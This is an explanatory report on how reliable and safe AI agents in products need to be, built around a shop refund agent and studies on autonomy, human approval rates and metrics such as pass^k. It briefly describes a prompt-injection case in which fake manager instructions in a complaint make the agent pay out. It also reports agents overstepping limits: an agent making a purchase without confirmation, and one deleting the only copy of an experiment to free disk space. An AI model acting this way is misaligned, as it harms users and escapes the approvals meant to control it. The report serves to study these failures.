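# Reliability, safety and privacy requirements for AI agents in products

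## What is an AI agent inside a product, and how much can it do on its own?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. For example, an agent can look up a customer's order and refund it, while a chatbot can tell the customer how to claim the refund. Companies now run agents in shops, banks, office software and customer service, often with nobody checking an action before it takes effect. The main consequence, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used products, is that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on what it wrote.

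Large firms have adopted AI agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports on McKinsey's yearly survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, against 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Customer service is further along. Dinheiro Vivo's *Mais de 65% das empresas já usam agentes de IA no atendimento* reports on a 2026 Salesforce survey of more than 3,000 service workers, which put the share of companies using agents in customer service at 66%, up from 39% in 2025. Salesforce sells these agents, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but a poll for another vendor, Sinch, found a similar share, nearly two-thirds, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

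The term itself has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. OpenAI's wording is about what the user gets, Anthropic's about how the thing works inside. Anyone trying to find out where an agent went wrong will get more help from a definition by three US agencies, which lists the parts. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes an agent as, typically, at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools and so with a range of actions to choose from. (The document has "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", because the present US administration prefers that term.)

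### One refund, step by step

An online shop might have a support agent that handles 10,000 requests a month. The agent can read orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and email customers. Four companies are involved. A model provider makes the AI model and rents out access to it. An agent builder supplies the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The shop is the deployer, the company that uses the agent to serve its own customers. A payment service moves the money.

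A customer writes that her $64 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

The model is a program on another company's computers that takes in text and returns text. It has no access to the shop's systems, so the scaffold has to gather everything relevant and send it: the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool, the customer's message and any notes from earlier contacts. After this reading step, the customer's message has already left the shop.

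Next the model decides what to do by writing text. It could write a reply to the customer, but here it writes a tool call. A tool is a function that the agent can call to get information or send something out, and a tool call consists of the tool's name and the details needed to run it, such as an order number. Both have to be right, since the correct refund tool with the wrong order number pays the wrong person. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that checks both. When a task needs tools, it counts a response as correct only if every tool and parameter matches the answer key. When a task needs none, the response is correct only if the agent called none.

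The scaffold then runs the look-up and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $64, delivered nine days ago. The model reads the longer text and writes a second call for a $64 refund. The scaffold checks that the amount is within the $200 limit and passes the request to the payment service. The model can only write requests, which the scaffold either carries out or rejects.

Builders in a hurry tend to skimp on checking whether an action worked. When an agent issues a refund, the payment service usually sends back a confirmation, the model writes an email to the customer, and the loop ends. Sometimes the service sends back nothing, and the refund may or may not have gone through. An agent that tries again could pay twice, so a careful one checks the payment's status first.

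*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls this cycle a sense-think-act loop and stresses that it can fail even when each output looks plausible by itself. Its examples include picking the wrong tool, skipping a check, retrying without end, calling for a human too late and relying on stale memory. Memory is whatever the scaffold keeps and feeds back to the model. This includes the growing text of messages and results within one request, and notes stored across requests. If the same customer writes again next month, the notes let the agent see that it has already refunded the kettle. A wrong note does lasting damage because the agent will read it again each time the customer writes.

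A good model therefore does not guarantee a good agent. Pan and colleagues count the data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as parts of the deployed system, and note that a change in a tool's format or an overly broad permission can undermine a capable model. If the payment service began to read amounts in cents, for example, the customer would get 64 cents even though the model's output had not changed.

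The four-company arrangement is simplified but resembles the real market. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of their 30 products relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whoever sold the product. When a business sets up its own agent on a vendor's platform, they describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it. Each company in the shop's chain is therefore responsible for a different part of the same refund.

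### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve or can step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the most widely borrowed scale, which defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces them back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels of driving automation.

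Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, who would happily approve every refund. The table therefore applies the scale with a member of the support staff as the user, because that person's involvement restrains the agent.

| Level | Role of the staff member | What happens to the kettle request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The staff member handles the case and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of the order or a draft email. |
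| 2 | Collaborator | The two split the work. The agent looks up the order and drafts the reply while the staff member settles the refund, and the staff member can take over the agent's share at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for guidance: this customer has reported two broken items this month, so would the shop prefer a refund or a replacement? |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles on a $64 refund, prepares it and waits for a yes or no. |
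| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the $64 and sends the email. Staff can read the log and can switch the agent off, but they have no other way to intervene. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent stops for a person in both. At level 3, the agent asks the person an open question and the person shapes the answer, while at level 4 it presents a finished proposal.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. They show the same request running at all five levels with the same model, tools and working environment. The shop could move the kettle refund from level 5 to level 4 by changing the scaffold, without a new model. By the same reasoning, a more capable model does not give the agent more autonomy unless somebody allows it. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act, which depends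 heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The shop can therefore reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for refunds, or reduce its agency by removing the refund tool.

The shop's agent, which gives refunds of up to $200 with nobody checking, does not fit neatly into the table. If it passes larger claims to a person for sign-off, it is strictly a level 4 agent, because level 5 allows no user involvement. Yet nobody checks the refund for a $64 kettle, and most customers would reasonably say that the agent acted alone. A newer scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles the case better. It separates what an agent may do from how independently it does it, and one of its levels covers agents that carry out consequential actions by themselves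 within a bounded authority. Refunds up to $200 fit that level, and larger refunds fit the level below, where the agent needs human approval first. Feng and colleagues' scale is still the better guide to what the staff will do day to day.

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, the level changes between setup and use. People configure the agent by hand, with some AI help, at levels 1 or 2, but once running it often works at levels 3 to 5, and an event such as an incoming email can start it with no human involved. The shop's agent works this way. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building such agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

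Observers can intervene only by switching the agent off, so it matters whether they can. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

Most large companies say they want far less autonomy than this. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a payments news and research firm, reported that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. These survey answers reflect what executives would allow, which may not match what their software already does.

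Requiring human approval has two weaknesses. First, the number of approvals can be large. If one request in five led to a refund and every refund needed sign-off, the shop's staff would face 2,000 approvals a month, about 95 each working day. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest start to approve without looking. Second, the agent has to recognise which actions need approval. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several failures of agents that had looked capable in testing.

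### Reliability, safety, security and privacy

An agent that acts on its own can fail in ways that need different fixes, though in everyday speech people tend to describe all of these failures as "unreliable" or "unsafe" behavior.

Reliability means doing the intended job dependably, under stated conditions and over a stated period. The agent fails at this when it refunds $64 for a kettle that the customer bought for $48 with a discount code, even though nobody attacked the shop or got hurt.

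Safety is about harm from the agent's actions. Suppose the customer adds that the kettle gave her a small electric shock. The agent refunds the right amount and sends the shop's usual email saying she may keep the faulty item or give it away. The agent has handled the refund correctly, but someone may still plug in the kettle and get a shock.

Security is about outsiders who steer the agent. For example, a fraudster might add fake shop instructions to a complaint, claiming that a manager has approved a $200 refund, and the agent pays it. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA make a similar distinction. Their term "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes cases caused mainly by prompt injection.

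Privacy is about where data goes. If two customers share a name, for example, an agent might open the wrong record and email one of them the other's home address and order history. ITPro reports that 74% of companies in the Sinch survey had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The most common reason was exposure of customer data (31%), ahead of made-up answers and damage to the brand (22%).

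One event can fall under several of these headings. If the fraudster's pasted lines ask for another customer's address, a security attack causes a loss of privacy. Researchers also define the categories differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They use it to mean only how severe the consequences of failures are, and they set deliberate attacks aside. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would look fine on average. Pan and colleagues use a broader definition that counts privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as reliability failures.

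The narrower terms are more useful to a shop deciding what to fix, though the wide view of reliability has some merit, since a customer whose address has leaked is unlikely to call the agent reliable. Teaching the agent to read discount codes doesn't stop the fraudster. The $200 limit caps what either mistake can cost on a single refund, but it doesn't prevent the agent from emailing a home address to a stranger.

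## How reliable must an agent be before it may act without a person checking?

The shop's agent already pays refunds of up to $200 without a person checking. Whether it should do so depends on how often it makes mistakes, how much they cost, and how many a person would have caught. The shop cannot measure any of these until it decides what counts as a mistake.

### What a reliability claim must contain

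A vendor's promise that its agent is "99% reliable" is too vague to check. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how the agent worked as well as its result. Under Pan and colleagues' broad definition, an agent that opens a stranger's record while issuing a correct $64 refund has failed. They count it as a success when an agent notices that it cannot support a conclusion and hands the case to a person. If a shop scored every hand-over as a failure, its agent would probably learn to guess instead.

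Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and limits that the claim covers. If the shop tested its agent on English-speaking customers with recent orders, the result does not carry over to a new Spanish-language store. Evidence combines tests before release with records from after release, and it goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. The payment service's switch to cents would be such a change.

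Incident counts also need to be divided by how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's records of self-driving tests from December 2017 to November 2019, which count every time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. A vendor who reports "only 12 incidents last year" has left out how much the agent was used.

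A usable claim for the shop might be that, based on last month's 10,000 requests, at most 1 request in 100 ends in a wrong payment, a wrong statement or unauthorised access to someone's data. The claim would apply only to customers who write in English about orders from the past 90 days, while refunds are capped at $200 and the payment service keeps its current data format.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a claim for agents in general. The engineering definition of reliability assumes agreement on what counts as failure and a known mix of demands, but an agent that browses the web can meet pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This objection is fair for a browser agent but much weaker for one that only handles refunds, which is a reason to give narrow agents autonomy first. Pan and colleagues advise writing the claim down before a system gets more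 autonomy, starting with tasks that a person confirms, and requiring approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.

### Why the bar rises when nobody checks

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. When a person reviews the output before it takes effect, a bad suggestion is an annoyance. Many programmers adopted AI coding assistants that still made plenty of mistakes, because they could catch the mistakes before the code reached the product. Without a reviewer, every error takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

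Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the same study, call this a reliability "discount" for tools whose output somebody reviews. The discount depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If staff catch 80% of errors, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time leaves as many uncaught errors as an unsupervised agent that is wrong 1% of the time. If staff catch only 10%, the supervised agent can be wrong only about 1.1% of the time to match the unsupervised one, so there is almost no discount.

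For autonomous work with high stakes, the blog post sets the bar at "three to five nines", or 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. At 10,000 requests a month, that range runs from ten failures a month to one every ten months. The post predicts that each extra nine will be about as hard to gain as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. It acknowledges that a straight line through its own data would put agents at 100% reliability within three years, but it rejects that projection because of a judgement about how engineering progress works, which the data do not settle.

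The reliability an agent needs does not depend on its autonomy alone, because some unsupervised work is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A model scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Such agents do not need 99.999% reliability. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends stricter thresholds for a customer-service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

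### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks seem to make any reliability requirement much harder to meet. Suppose a shop's agent takes 20 steps to process an exchange with a partial refund, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If every step must be right and errors are independent, it completes only 0.99^20, or about 82%, of exchanges correctly. To complete 99% correctly, it could make about one error in 2,000 steps. To complete 99.9% correctly, it could make about one in 20,000.

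Builders often keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and steps fail independently, all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

But real agents do not follow this curve. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models through simulated service tickets, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20 subtasks that build on one another. Multiplying the single-subtask success rates predicts that 41% of runs on the 20-part chains should pass. The actual figure was 74%, after the researchers excluded two groups of chains with many tasks that no model passed.

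Part of that gap comes from the grading. A long chain passes if its final answer and the earlier results it depends on are right, so an agent can skip other intermediate tasks without penalty. The median successful run on a 20-part chain made only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap arises because a model that handles the early parts of a simulated world tends to handle the later ones too.

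Agents also recover from some of their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and biology, and people marked the first mistake in each. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. If the shop's agent recovered at the same rate, the share of exchanges it handles correctly would rise from 82% to 87%. Programming agents recovered more often because tests and error messages caught mistakes they had missed. Computer-use agents tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. A refund system that confirms each payment gives the agent feedback it can use to recover.

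Mistakes are also linked. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. For a given error rate, linked mistakes can raise the share of tasks that succeed, because they fall in fewer tasks. If 100 tasks have 20 steps each and 1% of all steps are wrong, there are 20 wrong steps. Scattered at random, they spoil about 18 tasks, but in runs of four they spoil only five.

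The five are much worse, however. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step three may go on to refund that customer, email them and save a note about it, each step following sensibly from the last. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it. Some runs did lasting damage and still passed. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and finished its task after deleting the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

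Because errors are linked, a shop cannot calculate an agent's reliability by multiplying the success rates of its steps, and should measure success on whole tasks instead. Multiplying can also mislead when a second agent checks the first. If each misses one bad refund in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying without that independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

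### What aviation and industry ask for

Other industries have set numerical targets for decades. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, from the standard IEC 61508, for protective equipment such as a valve that shuts when pressure climbs too high. Higher levels permit a smaller chance that the equipment fails dangerously when needed. Rabanser and colleagues quote the strictest level as a chance below 1 in 100,000, though the standard's band for rarely used equipment at that level runs from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000.

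| System | What counts as a failure | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | A catastrophic failure | Under 1 per billion flight hours |
| Industrial protection, strictest level | A dangerous failure when the plant calls on it | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Industrial protection, lowest level | The same | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Autonomous agent with high stakes, as Rabanser and colleagues propose | A failed task | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
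| The shop's agent, in the claim above | A wrong payment or statement, or an unauthorised look at data | 1 in 100 |

The rows are not directly comparable because they use different units, such as an hour of flight and a refund. The top three rows also leave out harmless failures, such as a broken coffee machine on an airliner.

The most useful practice to borrow from aviation is sorting failures by severity. Aviation classes failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and requires the worst to be the rarest. The shop could tolerate one clumsy reply in 50 requests, one wrong refund in 100 and one leaked home address in a million, or about one leak every eight years at its volume. Requiring evidence before service also carries over to agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment.

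Many of the methods behind the aviation figure don't work for AI agents. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test by flying one aircraft, so engineers analyse how each part can fail and combine the rates, with backup systems designed to fail independently. Flight software must also behave the same way every time. An agent can respond differently to the same request on different days, and its failures tend to occur together, so engineers can't soundly combine the failure rates of its parts into a one-in-a-billion figure. At 10,000 requests a month, testing can't confirm even the shop's one-in-a-million target for leaked addresses, so the shop would have to rely on limits that stop the agent from sending addresses at all.

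### What a check costs

Most of what a shop's agent does would be far from catastrophic if it went wrong, so having a person check it makes sense when the mistakes they would prevent cost more than their time.

The agent gets 1% of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and each mistake costs the shop an average of $60 in overpaid refunds, repeat contacts and goodwill vouchers, for a total of $6,000 a month. Having a staff member review every request before the agent acts would cost $15,000 a month, at $1.50 for about three minutes of work per request. If reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes, they would save the shop $4,800, so checking every request would leave it $10,200 a month worse off.

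Reviewing a request saves money if the error rate, multiplied by the average cost of an error and the share of errors that reviewers catch, exceeds the cost of the review. Here, review prevents an expected 48 cents in losses per request (1% × $60 × 80%) but costs $1.50. With the other figures unchanged, review would save money if the agent were wrong more than about 3% of the time, or if an average error cost more than $187.50.

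If there is also one data leak a month on average, costing $50,000 in notifications, legal fees and lost customers, the expected monthly loss rises to $56,000. Reviewers who catch leaks as often as they catch bad refunds would then save $44,800 a month for the same $15,000. Review would pay for itself even if leaks came only about once every four months. A rare, expensive failure can therefore be enough to justify review, even when the average refund stays the same.

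The calculation includes only the shop's losses, so it omits harm to customers, such as the danger to someone whose home address reaches a violent former partner. The average loss is also a better guide for a large retailer than for a small one, because a single month with $50,000 in losses could close a corner shop.

Reviewing everything is the crudest option, since an agent that can flag its own doubtful cases needs less supervision. Agents with similar accuracy can still need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the shop's volume and price, that gap would cost $1,440 a month.

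All of these calculations assume that reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. With the leak included, review is no longer worthwhile if they catch fewer than about 27%.

### How many mistakes people catch

The largest direct measurement of whether people refuse dangerous actions comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company's coding agent switched from asking users to approve each action to using an automated check. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

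Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and people caught six of those, or 5%. If human and automated mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16. Adding a person behind the check therefore helped even less than people's overall catch rate of 13.6% would suggest, because people and the check tended to miss the same commands.

The human catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands may not hold in real use. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and programmers who click through prompts in the middle of other work may behave differently from shop staff with three minutes and an order record on the screen. The company also reports that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, against 2.4%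 under the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher to match what most people imagine when a human approves every action.

Part of the explanation is that people approve actions without looking, as Feng and colleagues warn. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. People seem to look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors.

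People miss errors even when they are alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the defect were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, meaning that people trust a machine's output more than their own checking justifies. A smooth, polite email about a refund encourages the same misplaced trust.

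Better displays have not yet stopped people from missing agents' errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read the agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so supervision has to happen while the agent works.

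Experienced users seem more willing to let agents act without approval. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the reasons for the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad actions went uninterrupted.

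The same study estimates that 73% of tool calls had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A model produced these estimates from isolated tool calls, nearly half of them in software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a change. The study counts emailing a customer as irreversible, and the shop's agent does that on every refund.

Most of this evidence concerns programmers, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight leans heavily on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so the 13.6% catch rate is not a reliable estimate for a refund desk. If it did hold there, the shop would spend $15,000 on review to prevent about $7,600 of the $56,000 in expected losses. The shop can measure its own rate with Anthropic's method, by adding a few fake bad refunds to the approval queue each week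 and counting how many the staff approve.

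## How is an agent's reliability measured?

To support its claim that at most 1 request in 100 goes wrong, the shop has to run the agent on test requests and count the failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that most researchers run an agent once on each task and report the share it completed. Two agents can get the same score this way even though a shop should treat them very differently.

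### Two agents that both score 90%

One run of each of the shop's test tasks can give two agents the same score of about 90%, even if they fail in different ways. The first agent might have a 90% chance of completing each task, while the second always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the other 10%, which might be orders paid for with gift cards.

Running each task eight times can distinguish between two agents that both have an average success rate of 90%. If the first agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, it gets a given task right all eight times with a probability of 0.9^8, or 43%. The second agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it gets 90% of them right all eight times.

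This quantity is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer service as a counterpart to pass@k, a programming measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The first agent scores almost 100% on pass@8 and the second 90%, which reverses their ranking. Pass@k suits work in which somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers do with code that has automatic tests, but a shop can't do this with refunds.

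Researchers estimate pass^k as the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If an agent gets a task right in 4 of 5 runs, those 5 runs form 10 pairs, and both runs succeed in 6 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

The second agent's pass^8 of 90% applies to eight attempts at the same request. Eight customers bring eight different requests, and on a random draw of requests either agent gets all eight right only 43% of the time, not 90%. Each would mishandle about 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 requests a month. The second agent is still much easier to manage, because the shop can find out that gift-card orders fail and send them to staff. The first agent's mistakes could occur on any request. It would also treat identical customers differently, which Rabanser and colleagues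 see as a risk to a company's reputation and possibly a legal liability.

Real agents fall between the two. In the first τ-bench tests, a model that completed about 61% of the retail tasks had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it was probably dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar mixture for a coding agent that attempted 32 test points five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale.

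A vendor who shows only an agent's best run hides how much its results vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task, but one of them could not repeat it.

### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency and three other properties with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

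| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail |
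| | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | The same, when users phrase requests differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | Both of the above in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
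| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. For the first of the two agents, p is 0.9 on every task, so the score is 0.8², or 0.64. For the second, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so the score is 1.0. An agent that always fails would also score 1.0, so the metric only makes sense alongside a success rate. Small samples also inflate the score. With five runs per task, the first agent would score about 0.71 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance.

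Before comparing published scores, it is worth checking which formula each one uses, because Rabanser and colleagues corrected this metric after an early version of their paper. In March 2026, the formula on Princeton's *Methodology* page gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as two in five.

The two metrics for actions differ in whether order counts. In one run, the shop's agent might look up the purchase, check the policy, pay the refund and send the email. In another, it might check the policy first. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score that ignores order is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements in a list of four, so the score that counts order is 0.5. The shop may not care about this swap, but it would care if the agent paid the refund before checking who the customer is.

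Each of the three robustness metrics is a ratio. Fault robustness is the success rate with faults divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% when tools fail scores 0.9, while an agent that succeeds only 40% of the time in both conditions scores 1.

To measure predictability, researchers first ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it got the task right. They then group tasks with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the tasks. The calibration score is 1 minus that error.

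Suppose both 90% agents report 90% confidence on every task. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their answers don't help the shop decide which refunds to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Both agents score 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both agents get 0.91. If the second agent reported 100% on the tasks it always solves and 0% on the gift-card orders, its Brier score would rise to 1.

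A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of research papers, objects that a model's reports of its own confidence are often poorly calibrated and change with the phrasing of the question. Rabanser and colleagues had already noted that companies using commercial models usually have no other measure, because the providers don't expose the models' internal probabilities. The timing is a bigger problem for a shop, because the agent rates its confidence after the task is over, when the refund has already been paid. A shop that wants to hold back doubtful refunds has to ask for the rating before payment and test how accurate those earlier ratings are.

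The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations. Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 requests, and 12 of the violations are low, 6 medium and 2 high, the average severity is 0.4 and the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.992. A second agent with only 8 violations in 1,000 requests, all high, gets the same score, though most shops would much prefer the first agent.

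The metric weights each error by its severity, which an AI judge grades from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions assign 6 to 8 to exposure of personal data. The metric treats that range as "medium", so a leaked home address counts half as much as a deleted database.

Rabanser and colleagues average only consistency, robustness and predictability into their overall score, because including safety would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of requests, or 100 disasters a month at the shop's volume, has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 on the other three properties, its average would be 0.80, and including safety would raise that to 0.85. The researchers therefore treat safety as a condition that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores.

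Averaging the remaining three is also questionable. The PREreview critic objects that equal weights make little sense across different uses and that the paper gives companies no method for choosing their own. In the overall score, steady running costs and giving the same customer the same answer each count for one-ninth. The shop would do better to ignore the total and set a minimum for each metric it cares about.

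### Breaking things on purpose

Rabanser and colleagues produced these scores by running agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change the company's mock database while following a written policy.

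τ-bench grades the records that the agent leaves behind. In one retail task a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only one or the other. She wants whichever saves her the most money and asks to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the right bottle to the right card, and if its messages contain both figures. The wording of the conversation can vary from run to run, since only one final state of the database is correct.

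To measure consistency, the researchers first run each task five times with nothing changed. Where they can, they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. They admit that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that do better at a higher setting.

Next they have a model write five versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. "My kettle arrived cracked and I would like a refund" might become "kettle came cracked, refund pls". Then they change the data formats. A departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field named "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". These changes all preserve the meaning, so the test would miss the payment service's switch from dollars to cents, which changes what a number means, and the shop would have to write its own test for that.

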